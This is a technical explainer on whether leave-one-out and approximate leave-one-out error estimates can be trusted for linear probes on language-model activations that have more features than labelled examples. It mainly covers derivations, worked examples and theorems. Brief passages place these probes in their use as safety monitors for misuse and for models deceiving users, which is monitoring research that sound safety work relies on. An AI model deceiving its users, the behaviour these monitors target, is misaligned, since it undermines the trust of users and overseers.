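# Can leave-one-out error estimates be trusted for linear probes with more features than labelled examples?

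## What is a linear probe, and why does its training accuracy say so little?

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal state of a neural network without changing the network. If a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers predicts some property of the input, such as whether an email is spam, the network carries information about that property in a simple form. A probe usually has thousands of weights and far fewer labelled examples to fit them to, so its score on those examples is almost worthless as a guide to its score on others. Anyone who wants to rely on the probe needs a different way to estimate its error.

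Most probes today target language models. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation at that layer and token position. To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled texts and runs the model on each one. The researcher then records one vector per text from a chosen layer and pairs it with the text's label. This vector is often the activation at the last token, though some researchers use the average over all tokens.

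Probes began as a diagnostic tool, and many researchers still use them to find out which concepts a model encodes. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on ordinary sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On English benchmarks of human judgements, the probe distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the model's own probabilities for them did.

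Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers later turned the diagnostic tool into a safety monitor, which flags misuse or deception while a model is running. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Anthropic found that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes used six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language-model monitors of similar accuracy. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) stresses that a probe can also score every token as the model produces it, so a monitor can interrupt an answer partway through.

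A third use is steering. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scales the probe's weight vector to length one and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations, which pushes the output towards or away from the concept. Steering uses the weights themselves, so if the probe has fitted noise, the steering direction is largely noise.

### The two standard probes

Let n be the number of labelled examples and p the number of features, that is, the length of the activation vector. Write $x_i$ for the activation of example i and $y_i$ for its label, +1 or −1. Both standard probes choose the weight vector $\hat{w}$ that minimises a training loss plus a penalty:

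$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i,\, x_i^\top w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The probe's score for an example is $x_i^\top w$, the sum of the features times their weights. The last term is the ridge penalty, which grows with the squared length of the weight vector, and λ sets its strength. The two probes differ only in the loss ℓ:

- Ridge regression uses the squared error, $\ell(y, z) = \frac{1}{2}(y - z)^2$. It treats the labels as numbers to hit.
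- Ridge-penalised logistic regression uses $\ell(y, z) = \log(1 + e^{-yz})$. This loss is small when the score has the same sign as the label and is far from zero.

Statisticians call both penalised generalised linear models, because the features enter the loss only through one weighted sum. Leave-one-out theory covers this whole family. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error* (Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki, 2020) starts from the same formula, with a general penalty in place of the ridge penalty. Logistic regression is the more common choice for monitoring, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) uses it as the baseline for comparing other methods. Most probes also include an intercept, a constant added to every score, which is usually not penalised.

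Values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable. The formula above sums the loss over the examples, but Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues average it, which divides λ by n. Common software uses C, the inverse of λ.

The number of features depends on the model. It is 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and 8,192 for Llama-3.3-70B. Labelled examples are much scarcer than features. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained honesty probes on the 70B model with 340 negative examples and as few as one positive, so there were about 24 times as many features as examples. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether a language model represents options it has not yet chosen, the activations had 5,376 features and one series of probes used between about 218 and 852 training examples. Wang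 and colleagues avoided this shortage by corrupting 50,000 sentences to make labels automatically, but verified cases of a model deceiving its users are harder to obtain.

### Perfect fits to arbitrary labels

Stack the n activations as the rows of a matrix X. The probe's scores on the training examples are then Xw, and a probe that hits every label exactly is a solution of Xw = y, which is n equations in p unknowns. Suppose that p is at least n and that the activations are in general position, which here means that no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Then the n-by-n matrix $XX^\top$ has an inverse, and

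$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

solves the equations, because multiplying it by X gives back y. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this short argument to show that training data are separable when features far outnumber examples, meaning that some linear classifier labels all of them correctly. Nothing in the argument depends on where y came from. True labels, shuffled labels and coin flips all have a solution.

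For example, a linear probe with two features can fit every labelling of two examples whose activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weights (1, 0) give the labels +1 and +1, the weights (1, −2) give +1 and −1, and reversing the signs of these weights gives the other two labellings. General position can fail in practice. The most obvious case is when two texts have identical activations but different labels, because no classifier can then get both right.

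A linear classifier can still separate many labellings when n exceeds p. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of the $2^n$ possible labellings of n points a linear classifier can separate. It can separate all of them up to n = p and exactly half at n = 2p. When n is large, the share falls sharply around n = 2p. According to a large-sample approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a classifier on 450 features can separate fewer than one in a thousand random labellings of 1,000 examples, while a classifier on 550 features can separate more than 999 in a thousand.

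*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends Cover's threshold to labels that depend on the features, assuming that the features are Gaussian. A real signal makes separation easier. So does class imbalance, even with no signal. When 90% of the labels are positive, the data become separable once p/n exceeds 0.255, compared with 0.5 for balanced labels. A probe with 4,096 features can therefore perfectly fit balanced random labels on up to about 8,000 training examples, and random labels that are 90% positive on up to about 16,000. Monitoring data tend to be imbalanced in this way because the behaviour of interest is rare.

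Linear separation is also common in real activations, which are not Gaussian. Gao and colleagues looked for a perfect linear separator of the training data at 28 layers for each of six datasets, and found one in 152 of the 168 cases. The true count may be higher, because their solver sometimes stopped before converging and could have missed a separator.

When a probe has more features than labelled examples, it is about equally likely to score perfectly on its training data whether the activations encode the concept or the labels are random. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence for either. For this reason, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, disregards training accuracy for a probe with 8,192 features and 100 examples.

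Separability also means that logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution. Suppose that w separates the data, so that $y_i x_i^\top w$ is positive for every example. Scaling w up increases all of these products, which shrinks every loss term $\log(1 + e^{-y_i x_i^\top w})$. An example whose product is 1 contributes a loss of 0.31, which falls to 0.007 if the weights are multiplied by five and to 0.00005 if they are multiplied by ten. The total loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimize it.

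Software will still return an answer, but the length of the weight vector depends on when the solver stopped. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that under plain gradient descent the weights grow without limit, while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest training examples. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can converge to a different direction.

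The ridge penalty removes the problem by ensuring that exactly one finite set of weights minimises the penalised loss. Weights of zero give a total loss of n log 2 and no penalty, so the penalised loss at the best weights is at most n log 2, and their squared length is at most (2n log 2)/λ. The best weights are unique because the penalised loss curves upwards in every direction of the weights. If the probe has an intercept, the training data must also contain both classes. Any method that estimates error by refitting the probe needs one finite solution, since otherwise a refit has no definite weights to compare.

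The penalty does not make training accuracy informative. For ridge regression without an intercept, the gap between the labels and the fitted scores is $\lambda (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y$, where I is the identity matrix. With 100 examples and 4,096 independent features, each scaled to variance one, $XX^\top$ is roughly 4,096 times the identity. At λ = 1, the scores therefore differ from the labels by about one part in 4,000. At λ = 1,000, they shrink to about four fifths of the labels, but every score still has the correct sign. Both results hold for random labels as well as true ones.

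### Error on new examples

The quantity of interest is the out-of-sample error, the expected loss of the fitted probe on a new example from the same population. In the notation of Rahnama Rad and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{out}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(y_o,\, x_o^\top \hat{w}) \mid D\right]$$

where $(x_o, y_o)$ is the new example, D is the training data and φ is a measure of error. This can be the training loss again, or simply one for a wrong classification and zero for a right one. The condition on D means that the weights stay fixed and only the new example varies. The formula therefore describes the one probe that the researcher actually has, and not the average probe that other samples of the same size would have produced. For a probe trained on balanced coin flips the out-of-sample error rate is 50%, whatever its training accuracy.

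Some classical criteria, such as Akaike's, estimate the error on new labels for the same inputs rather than the error on new inputs. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, point out that these two errors are close when examples far outnumber features, but differ when the number of examples is similar to or smaller than the number of features, as is typical for probes.

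There are three common ways to estimate out-of-sample error from labelled data. The simplest is to hold out some examples, train on the rest and measure the error on the held-out examples. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into k parts, trains k probes, each on all parts but one, and averages their errors on the parts left out. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case where k equals n, the number of labelled examples. It trains n probes, each on n − 1 examples, and tests each on the remaining one.

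A held-out set is the cleanest of these when labels are plentiful. With only 100 labels, setting aside 20 leaves 80 for training, and 20 test examples measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of about nine percentage points. The problem is worse when positives are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set in their main experiments because, they argued, someone with a handful of confirmed cases of misalignment could not spare any. Losing training examples may matter less than having so few to test on. In their spam experiments, doubling the number of real positives from a starting point of one to ten raised AUROC (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) by only about 0.026, whereas a test set with five positives can measure the share of positives caught only in steps of 20 points.

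K-fold cross-validation tests on every example, but each of its probes trains on fewer examples than the final probe does. This difference matters when features outnumber examples. Rahnama Rad and colleagues simulated a penalised linear regression with 2,000 features and 500 examples and found that three, five and seven folds all overestimated the error, by less as the number of folds increased. Rahnama Rad and Maleki saw the same pattern with 1,000 features and 250 examples, and leave-one-out had the least bias of the methods they compared. Neither simulation used activations, but *Before the Choice* suggests how steeply a real probe's score can rise with the number of training examples. On one of its control tests, the score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 to 421 to 852 examples, so an estimate from probes trained on half the data would have been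 far too low for the probe trained on all of it.

Leave-one-out comes closest to testing the final probe, because each refit omits only one example. It also uses every label for both training and testing, which helps when labels are scarce. However, it requires n refits for n examples. With 100 examples and one probe for each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, that means training 8,000 probes, before any search over λ.

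## How is the leave-one-out estimate computed, and when is the fast formula accurate?

For ridge regression, every held-out prediction can be computed exactly from a single fit to all the data, without running the n refits. Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but applying one correction to the full fit usually gives predictions close to those from the refits.

### The exact shortcut for ridge regression

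The ridge weights have a closed form. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives $\hat{w} = A^{-1} X^\top y$, where $A = X^\top X + \lambda I$. Removing example i subtracts $x_i x_i^\top$ from A and $x_i y_i$ from $X^\top y$. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after such a change:

$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1} x_i x_i^\top A^{-1}}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top A^{-1} x_i$$

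The leverage $h_i$ is how much the probe's score for example i rises when that example's label rises by one and nothing else changes. With a positive penalty, leverage is at least zero and below one.

Multiplying the identity by $x_i^\top$ on the left collapses the right-hand side to $x_i^\top A^{-1} / (1 - h_i)$. Write $\hat{w}_{-i}$ for the weights fitted without example i. Its score under those weights is then

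$$x_i^\top \hat{w}_{-i} = \frac{x_i^\top A^{-1} (X^\top y - x_i y_i)}{1 - h_i} = \frac{x_i^\top \hat{w} - h_i y_i}{1 - h_i}$$

Subtracting this from $y_i$ gives the shortcut:

$$y_i - x_i^\top \hat{w}_{-i} = \frac{y_i - x_i^\top \hat{w}}{1 - h_i}$$

The held-out residual is the training residual divided by one minus the leverage. An example with a training residual of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.9 has a held-out residual of 1.

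The matrix A has p rows and p columns, which for 8,192 features means 67 million entries. When p exceeds n it is cheaper to work with $K = XX^\top$, the n-by-n matrix of inner products between examples. The training residuals are $\lambda (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$, and one minus the leverage of example i is λ times the i-th diagonal entry of $(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$. The two factors of λ cancel:

$$y_i - x_i^\top \hat{w}_{-i} = \frac{[(K + \lambda I)^{-1} y]_i}{[(K + \lambda I)^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

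The n-by-n form is also less prone to rounding error because it avoids subtracting the leverage from one. With 4,096 independent features of variance one and λ = 0.001, one minus the leverage is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. That is only about four times the gap between one and the next smaller 32-bit floating-point number, so the subtraction loses nearly all the precision.

With no penalty, the usual shortcut becomes zero divided by zero, because the probe fits every label exactly and every leverage equals one. *Algebraic and Statistical Properties of the Ordinary Least Squares Interpolator* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2024) points this out and proves that $[K^{-1} y]_i / [K^{-1}]_{ii}$ still gives the correct held-out residuals for the shortest weight vector that fits the data, provided K has an inverse.

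The shortcut still works with an unpenalised intercept, but the leverages change. The researcher subtracts the mean activation from every example, computes the leverages from the centred K, and adds 1/n to each. The result matches refits that re-estimate the intercept each time an example is left out. However, if the researcher also rescales every feature by its standard deviation across all n examples, the shortcut matches refits that keep those standard deviations, not refits that recompute them.

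### A worked example

Take three examples with labels +1, +1 and −1, a probe without an intercept, and λ = 0.5. Each activation has length one, the first two have an inner product of 0.5, and the third is at right angles to both. The number of features does not matter beyond this, since only K enters the formula:

$$K + \lambda I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (K + \lambda I)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 & 0 \\ -0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

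Multiplying the inverse by the labels gives (0.5, 0.5, −2/3). Dividing each entry by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse gives held-out residuals of 2/3, 2/3 and −1, so the held-out predictions are 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

Refitting without the first example confirms the first of these. The two remaining activations are at right angles, so K + λI is 1.5 times the identity, and the weight vector is 2/3 of the second activation minus 2/3 of the third. The first activation has inner products 0.5 with the second and 0 with the third, so its score is 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3.

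The training scores are 0.75, 0.75 and −0.67, all with the correct sign. The mean squared error is 0.08 on the training data and 0.63 under leave-one-out. The third example gets a held-out score of exactly zero because the other two carry no information about it.

The same algebra works for holding out several examples at once. For a set F of held-out examples, the residuals are the inverse of the F-by-F block of $(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$, multiplied by the entries of $(K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$ in F. Holding out the first two examples together gives each a residual of 1, and so a prediction of 0. The earlier predictions of 1/3 came entirely from each example's similarity to the other.

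### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each leverage in the shortcut with the average leverage. With H for the matrix that turns labels into training scores, whose diagonal entries are the leverages, the average is tr(H)/n and

$$\mathrm{GCV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{y_i - x_i^\top \hat{w}}{1 - \mathrm{tr}(H)/n} \right)^2$$

In the example, the leverages are 0.625, 0.625 and 0.667, their average is 0.639, and GCV is 0.60, against 0.63 for exact leave-one-out.

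The replacement is harmless when all leverages are similar. *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference I* (Bellec, 2025) proves that they are similar for squared-error regression with a convex penalty if the features and the label noise are Gaussian. With high probability, no leverage differs from the average by more than a constant times $\sqrt{\log(n)/n}$. The proof relies on the fact that randomly rotating the n examples leaves the distribution of Gaussian data unchanged, which makes any one example unlikely to have a leverage far from the average. At n = 100 the square root is 0.21, but the theorem does not give a value for the constant.

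GCV can be very inaccurate when a few examples have unusual activations. Suppose nine examples in ten have a leverage of 0.5 and the rest have 0.95. Exact leave-one-out multiplies the residuals of the unusual examples by 20, but GCV multiplies them by 2.2. There is little reason to use GCV for a ridge probe with a few hundred examples, because the exact formula needs the same matrix.

### Approximate leave-one-out for logistic probes

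The ridge shortcut is exact because the squared error has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of the logistic loss depends on the score, so removing an example and refitting changes the curvature at all the others. Approximate leave-one-out (ALO) leaves out that change. It starts at the full fit and takes one step of Newton's method towards the refit. This step replaces the training loss without the removed example with the quadratic that matches its slope and curvature at the full fit, and moves to the minimum of that quadratic.

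Write $\ell'_i$ and $\ell''_i$ for the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the score of example i, both at the full fit. The slope of the full penalised loss is zero there. Removing example i takes away its contribution, which leaves a slope of $-x_i \ell'_i$. The curvature of the full penalised loss is

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell''_j x_j x_j^\top + \lambda I$$

and removing example i leaves $J - \ell''_i x_i x_i^\top$. The Newton step therefore changes the weights by $(J - \ell''_i x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} x_i \ell'_i$. Applying the Sherman–Morrison identity again gives the approximate held-out score $\tilde{z}_i$:

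$$\tilde{z}_i = x_i^\top \hat{w} + \frac{\ell'_i \, a_i}{1 - \ell''_i a_i}, \qquad a_i = x_i^\top J^{-1} x_i$$

For the logistic loss, $\ell'_i$ is $-y_i$ times the probe's probability for the wrong label. Its size measures the example's remaining pull on the weights, and its sign makes the correction move the score away from the correct label. $a_i$ is the distance the score moves per unit of pull. The product $\ell''_i a_i$ is the leverage, and dividing by one minus the leverage removes the example's own contribution to the curvature. The ALO estimate is the average loss at these corrected scores. With squared error, $\ell''_i$ equals one and the formula reduces to the exact shortcut.

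On the three examples above, a logistic probe with λ = 0.5 gives the first example a training score of 0.880. ALO corrects this to 0.336, and an actual refit gives 0.337.

Rahnama Rad and Maleki proposed ALO in this general form. Statisticians had applied similar corrections to ridge-penalised logistic regression since the early 1990s, but nobody knew how well they worked in high dimensions outside linear ridge regression. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) applies the version of ALO for the weights to conformal prediction, a method that attaches error guarantees to individual predictions.

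For a probe, J is a p-by-p matrix, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Rahnama Rad and Maleki rewrite the calculation so that it inverts only an n-by-n matrix. With D for the diagonal matrix of the $\ell''_i$, the factors $a_i$ are the diagonal entries of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \left[ K - K D^{1/2} \left( \lambda I + D^{1/2} K D^{1/2} \right)^{-1} D^{1/2} K \right]$$

The number of operations falls to the order of n³ + n²p. With 100 examples and 8,192 features, that is about 80 million instead of more than 500 billion.

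### Weak penalties and high leverage

ALO is accurate when the refit stays close to the full fit, so that the quadratic still describes the loss at the new weights. A weak penalty lets the refit move further away. For instance, a linear probe can separate two examples with opposite labels whose activations have length one and an inner product of 0.9, even though the activations are nearly identical. With λ = 0.5, ALO gives the positive example a held-out score of −0.600 and a refit gives −0.607. With λ = 0.001, the scores are −3.84 and −4.72, so ALO estimates a logistic loss of 3.86 when the true held-out loss is 4.73.

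Separable data cause this because a weakly penalised probe can push all its training scores far from zero, where the logistic loss is almost flat. In the second fit, the training scores are ±3.36 and the loss curvature is 0.03, compared with 0.25 at a score of zero. When one of the two examples is removed, the weights move a long way, and the curvature at the remaining example falls by a factor of about six during the refit. The Newton step is too short because it uses the old curvature. Three more Newton steps correct this, taking the score from −3.84 to −4.72.

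High leverage magnifies whatever error remains. If the true leverage is 0.50 and the computed value is 0.51, the factor 1/(1 − leverage) is off by 2%. If the true value is 0.95 and the computed value is 0.96, the factor is off by 25%. Bellec (2026), in *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II*, proves a lower bound on the denominator that shows how the penalty controls this. For a ridge penalty it implies

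$$1 - \ell''_i a_i \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \ell''_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

An activation with 4,096 features of variance one has a squared length of about 4,096. At the largest possible curvature, 0.25, the lower bound on the denominator is 0.49 for λ = 1,000 but only 0.001 for λ = 1. The actual denominator may be much larger, but nothing guarantees that when the penalty is weak.

Near-zero curvature also causes a purely numerical problem. Many papers write the correction as $(\ell'_i / \ell''_i)$ times the leverage divided by one minus the leverage. In 32-bit arithmetic, a predicted probability rounds to exactly one once the score passes about 18. The computed curvature is then zero and the ratio is undefined. The form with $a_i$ avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the curvature.

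Rahnama Rad and Maleki saw the same weakness in their simulations, which had five times as many examples as features, equal numbers of each, or a tenth as many examples as features. ALO stayed close to exact leave-one-out over a wide range of λ but became less accurate at extremely small values, especially with more features than examples. They did not consider this serious, because the λ with the lowest estimated error tended to be far from those values. That reasoning assumes the researcher tunes λ. Fixing λ = 1, the default in the scikit-learn library, may put a probe with thousands of features well inside the range where ALO is inaccurate.

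### Theorems on the gap between ALO and exact leave-one-out

Four theorems bound the error from replacing the refits with ALO. Rahnama Rad and Maleki proved the first, for smooth penalties such as ridge. Bellec's 2025 paper added two penalties with kinks: the elastic net, which combines the ridge penalty with one on the absolute size of the weights, and the group lasso, which can set whole groups of weights to zero. Bellec's second paper, from November 2026, covers every strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a broad class of sparse penalties with a ridge term added.

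All four allow more features than examples and work in the proportional regime, where n and p grow together at a fixed ratio. They also assume independent examples with Gaussian features.

| Theorem | Further assumptions | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rahnama Rad and Maleki | Largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance of order 1/p; smooth loss; total curvature bounded away from zero | Order 1/√p, up to logarithms, for every held-out score at once |
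| Bellec, 2025 | Smooth loss with bounded slope and curvature; strongly convex penalty, scaled to the feature covariance | Order 1/√n for the average loss |
| Bellec, 2026 | As in 2025, but the curvature of the loss may jump | Order 1/n for the expected squared gap in scores; order 1/√n for the average loss |
| Lin and colleagues | All eigenvalues of the feature covariance of order 1/p; penalty strengths fixed and positive; smooth loss | Order (log n)^{3/2}/√n for the average loss, leaving out the Newton step's own error |

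The logistic loss meets the conditions on the loss in every row. For classification, Bellec also assumes that the label depends only on one weighted sum of the features and on randomness independent of the features. Labels generated by a logistic model satisfy this assumption, and the probe's loss does not have to match the way the labels were generated.

Bellec's 2026 paper includes proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. They cover the error bounds and the construction of the matrix that replaces $J^{-1}$ when the penalty has kinks. If ALO fails on a real probe, the cause is therefore probably a violated assumption rather than a mistake in the derivation. The same theorem covers a version that replaces the individual factors $a_i / (1 - \ell''_i a_i)$ with one number for all examples, computed from the feature covariance. This version is closely related to GCV,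 but a researcher with a hundred examples rarely knows the covariance of several thousand features.

Unlike a ridge probe, a sparse probe gives most features a weight of exactly zero, so removing one example can change which features it uses. ALO keeps that set of features fixed. Lin and colleagues prove that the set changes little enough for ALO's error to shrink at the rate in the table. An earlier analysis by Auddy and colleagues, which also tracked changes in the set, gave a rate of only about $n^{-1/24}$ for squared-error regression with the elastic net. Bellec's 2025 paper had already obtained 1/√n for the elastic net and the group lasso without tracking the set. Lin and colleagues omit the analysis of the Newton step, which they regard as essentially the same as in Rahnama Rad and Maleki's proof.

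These rates are of little use for a probe with 100 examples. The quantity (log n)^{3/2}/√n, in the exact form that Lin and colleagues use, is 1.3 at n = 100 and 0.33 at n = 10,000, before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant. Bellec's constants depend on the ratio of features to examples and on the strength of the penalty, and Bellec doesn't give usable values for them either.

For probes, the bound's dependence on the penalty λ matters most. Rahnama Rad and Maleki's bound contains the minimum curvature of the penalised loss raised to the power −5. When features outnumber examples, the data add no curvature in some directions of the weights, so the minimum is exactly λ, and halving λ can multiply the bound by up to 32. Their theorem also assumes features are scaled so that a typical activation vector has a length of about one. For 4,096 features of variance one, converting to that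 scale divides λ by 4,096, so a penalty of 1 becomes 0.00024.

Bellec's condition is easier to check. For a ridge penalty, it requires λ to be at least nμ times the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, where μ is a fixed positive number. The guarantee weakens as μ shrinks. With 100 examples, λ = 1,000 and independent features of variance one, μ can be as large as 10. If there are instead 4,096 features of variance one and a single direction accounts for a tenth of their total variance, the largest eigenvalue is about 410 and μ can be at most 0.024.

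The theorems do not cover two common practices in probing: leaving the intercept unpenalised, and measuring classification error or AUROC. They require a penalty that curves upwards in every direction, which an unpenalised intercept breaks. Their bounds on the average loss also require a measure of error that changes gradually with the score, as the logistic loss does, but classification error jumps from zero to one when a score crosses zero, and AUROC compares pairs of examples. The bounds on the scores still help with classification error, because ALO can misjudge only those examples whose exact held-out score is closer to zero than the approximation error. In Rahnama Rad and Maleki's simulations of sparse logistic regression, ALO followed the exact leave-one-out classification error.

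ALO may also be accurate when the features are not Gaussian. Rahnama Rad and Maleki state that their proof needs only minor changes to cover other features with similarly thin tails. They also tested ALO on recordings of neurons in a rat's brain, with 3,133 examples and 10,000 features. ALO stayed close to exact leave-one-out, even though most entries of the feature matrix were zero and the features were therefore not Gaussian.

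None of these theorems compares leave-one-out with the out-of-sample error, a separate gap that Rahnama Rad and colleagues bound and the next section covers.

### When to refit instead

In that neural example, ALO took 7 seconds on a laptop and exact leave-one-out took 60,428 seconds, or almost 17 hours. Most probes have far fewer examples, so the time saved is often too small to matter.

A ridge-penalised logistic probe depends on the activations only through K, so a researcher can replace each activation with n coordinates that have the same inner products without changing any fitted score. One Newton step then takes roughly n³ operations, and all n refits take about 10n⁴ if each uses ten steps. At ten billion operations per second, a modest rate for a laptop, that is a tenth of a second for 100 examples, about a minute for 500 and nearly a day for 3,000. The 8,000 refits for 100 examples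 and 80 layers take less than ten seconds. Starting each refit from the full fit is faster still, because the first step is then ALO itself and a few more are usually enough to converge.

For a single probe with up to about 500 examples, exact refitting is better because it avoids approximation error and takes almost no extra compute. ALO is worth using with thousands of examples, or with several hundred when comparing many layers and penalties. In those cases, it is worth refitting exactly without each of the twenty or so highest-leverage examples and comparing the resulting scores with ALO's. If they disagree, the penalty is probably too weak for the approximation to be accurate.

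## What do the theorems guarantee when features outnumber examples?

Leave-one-out error estimates stay accurate in large samples even when a probe has many more features than examples. Rahnama Rad and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under weak conditions on the data, the squared gap between the estimate and the out-of-sample error, averaged over datasets, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Their proof also gives an explicit bound on the gap, but for a probe with 100 examples and a default penalty the bound is far too large to be useful.

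### The 1/n bound and its assumptions

Write LOO for the average held-out loss over the n refits. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds its mean squared distance from the out-of-sample error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left(\mathrm{LOO} - \mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{out}}\right)^2 \leq \frac{C_v}{n}, \qquad C_v = V + 2B + 2\sqrt{B(V + B)}, \qquad B = \left(\frac{c_0 c_1 \rho}{\nu}\right)^2 \frac{n}{p}$$

The expectation averages over datasets, but for each dataset $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the error of the one probe fitted to it. V measures how much a refitted probe's loss varies from one new example to the next. The other constants come from the assumptions:

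- **Independent examples.** Each activation and its label are an independent draw from one population, and every feature has mean zero.
- **No dominant direction.** The largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, which is the variance of the activations along their most variable direction, is at most ρ/p.
- **A smooth convex loss with bounded slope.** The slope of the training loss is at most $c_0$, and the slope of the measure of error φ is at most $c_1$ in root mean square. Both functions must be twice differentiable.
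- **Curvature bounded below.** The penalised loss curves upwards by at least ν in every direction of the weights, including after the removal of one or two examples. A ridge penalty ensures this with ν = λ.

The bound holds for any n and p. If n and p grow at a fixed ratio, even with n/p far below one, and ρ, λ and the slopes stay fixed, then $C_v$ stays bounded and the squared gap shrinks as 1/n.

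The theorem does not require that only a few features matter (sparsity), that the features are Gaussian, or that they are independent of one another. The mean-zero condition is also easy to relax, because the proof uses it only to compute the mean square of a new example's score. The same argument works for uncentred activations if ρ/p bounds the largest eigenvalue of their matrix of mean products. A large average activation can make that eigenvalue much larger, so centring helps.

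The paper also states a model in which each label depends on the activation only through one weighted sum of the features, but the proofs of Theorem 1 and the corollary for ridge-penalised logistic regression don't use it. They require only that the examples are drawn independently from one population. The labels can therefore depend on the activations in any way, or not at all. If the labels are coin flips, for example, the probe's leave-one-out error should be near chance once n is large.

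Squared error has no fixed limit on its slope, so Theorem 1 does not cover ridge regression. A second theorem in the same paper replaces the fixed limit with one on the average eighth power of the slope, and adds a limit on the average fourth power of the activation's length. The paper checks these conditions for a linear model with Gaussian noise, which ±1 labels do not follow, but the conditions also hold for ±1 labels when the features are Gaussian. Comparing the fitted weights with zero weights shows that their squared length is at most n/λ, which limits how large the scores on new examples typically get. The exact shortcut then shows that a training residual is never larger than the held-out residual for the same example.

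When features outnumber examples, only the penalty can supply the required curvature, although the data alone can supply it when examples outnumber features and the loss is strongly curved. The theorem does not cover an unpenalised intercept, for the same reason that the theorems on ALO do not.

### Why one example matters so little to new scores

The proof splits the gap in two. Let R(w) be the expected loss of fixed weights w on a new example. Then

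$$\mathrm{LOO} - \mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\phi(y_i, x_i^\top \hat{w}_{-i}) - R(\hat{w}_{-i})\right] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R(\hat{w}_{-i}) - R(\hat{w})\right]$$

The second sum is the bias from testing probes trained on n − 1 examples instead of the probe trained on all n. It is small if removing one example barely changes the expected loss. As in the derivation of ALO, removing example i leaves a slope of length $|\ell'_i| \lVert x_i \rVert$ at the full fit. Since the remaining loss curves upwards by at least ν in every direction, its minimum cannot be far away:

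$$\lVert \hat{w} - \hat{w}_{-i} \rVert \leq \frac{|\ell'_i| \, \lVert x_i \rVert}{\nu}$$

This change in the weights does not shrink as n and p grow, but its effect on a new example does, because a new activation is independent of the change and two independent vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. The mean squared change in a new score is at most ρ/p times the squared length of the change in the weights. In the theorem's scaling, an activation has a mean squared length of at most ρ, so the mean squared change in expected loss is at most $c_0^2 c_1^2 \rho^2 / (p\nu^2)$, which equals B/n.

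High dimension therefore helps here, except with the removed example. The change in the weights depends on that example's own activation and is usually not at right angles to it, which is why training error can be far too low while the leave-one-out estimate is accurate.

The first sum is the random error of the estimate. Each of its n terms has mean zero, because the probe that scores example i was trained without it. The variance of their average would be V/n if the terms were independent, but they are dependent because example 1 helps train the probe that scores example 2, and vice versa.

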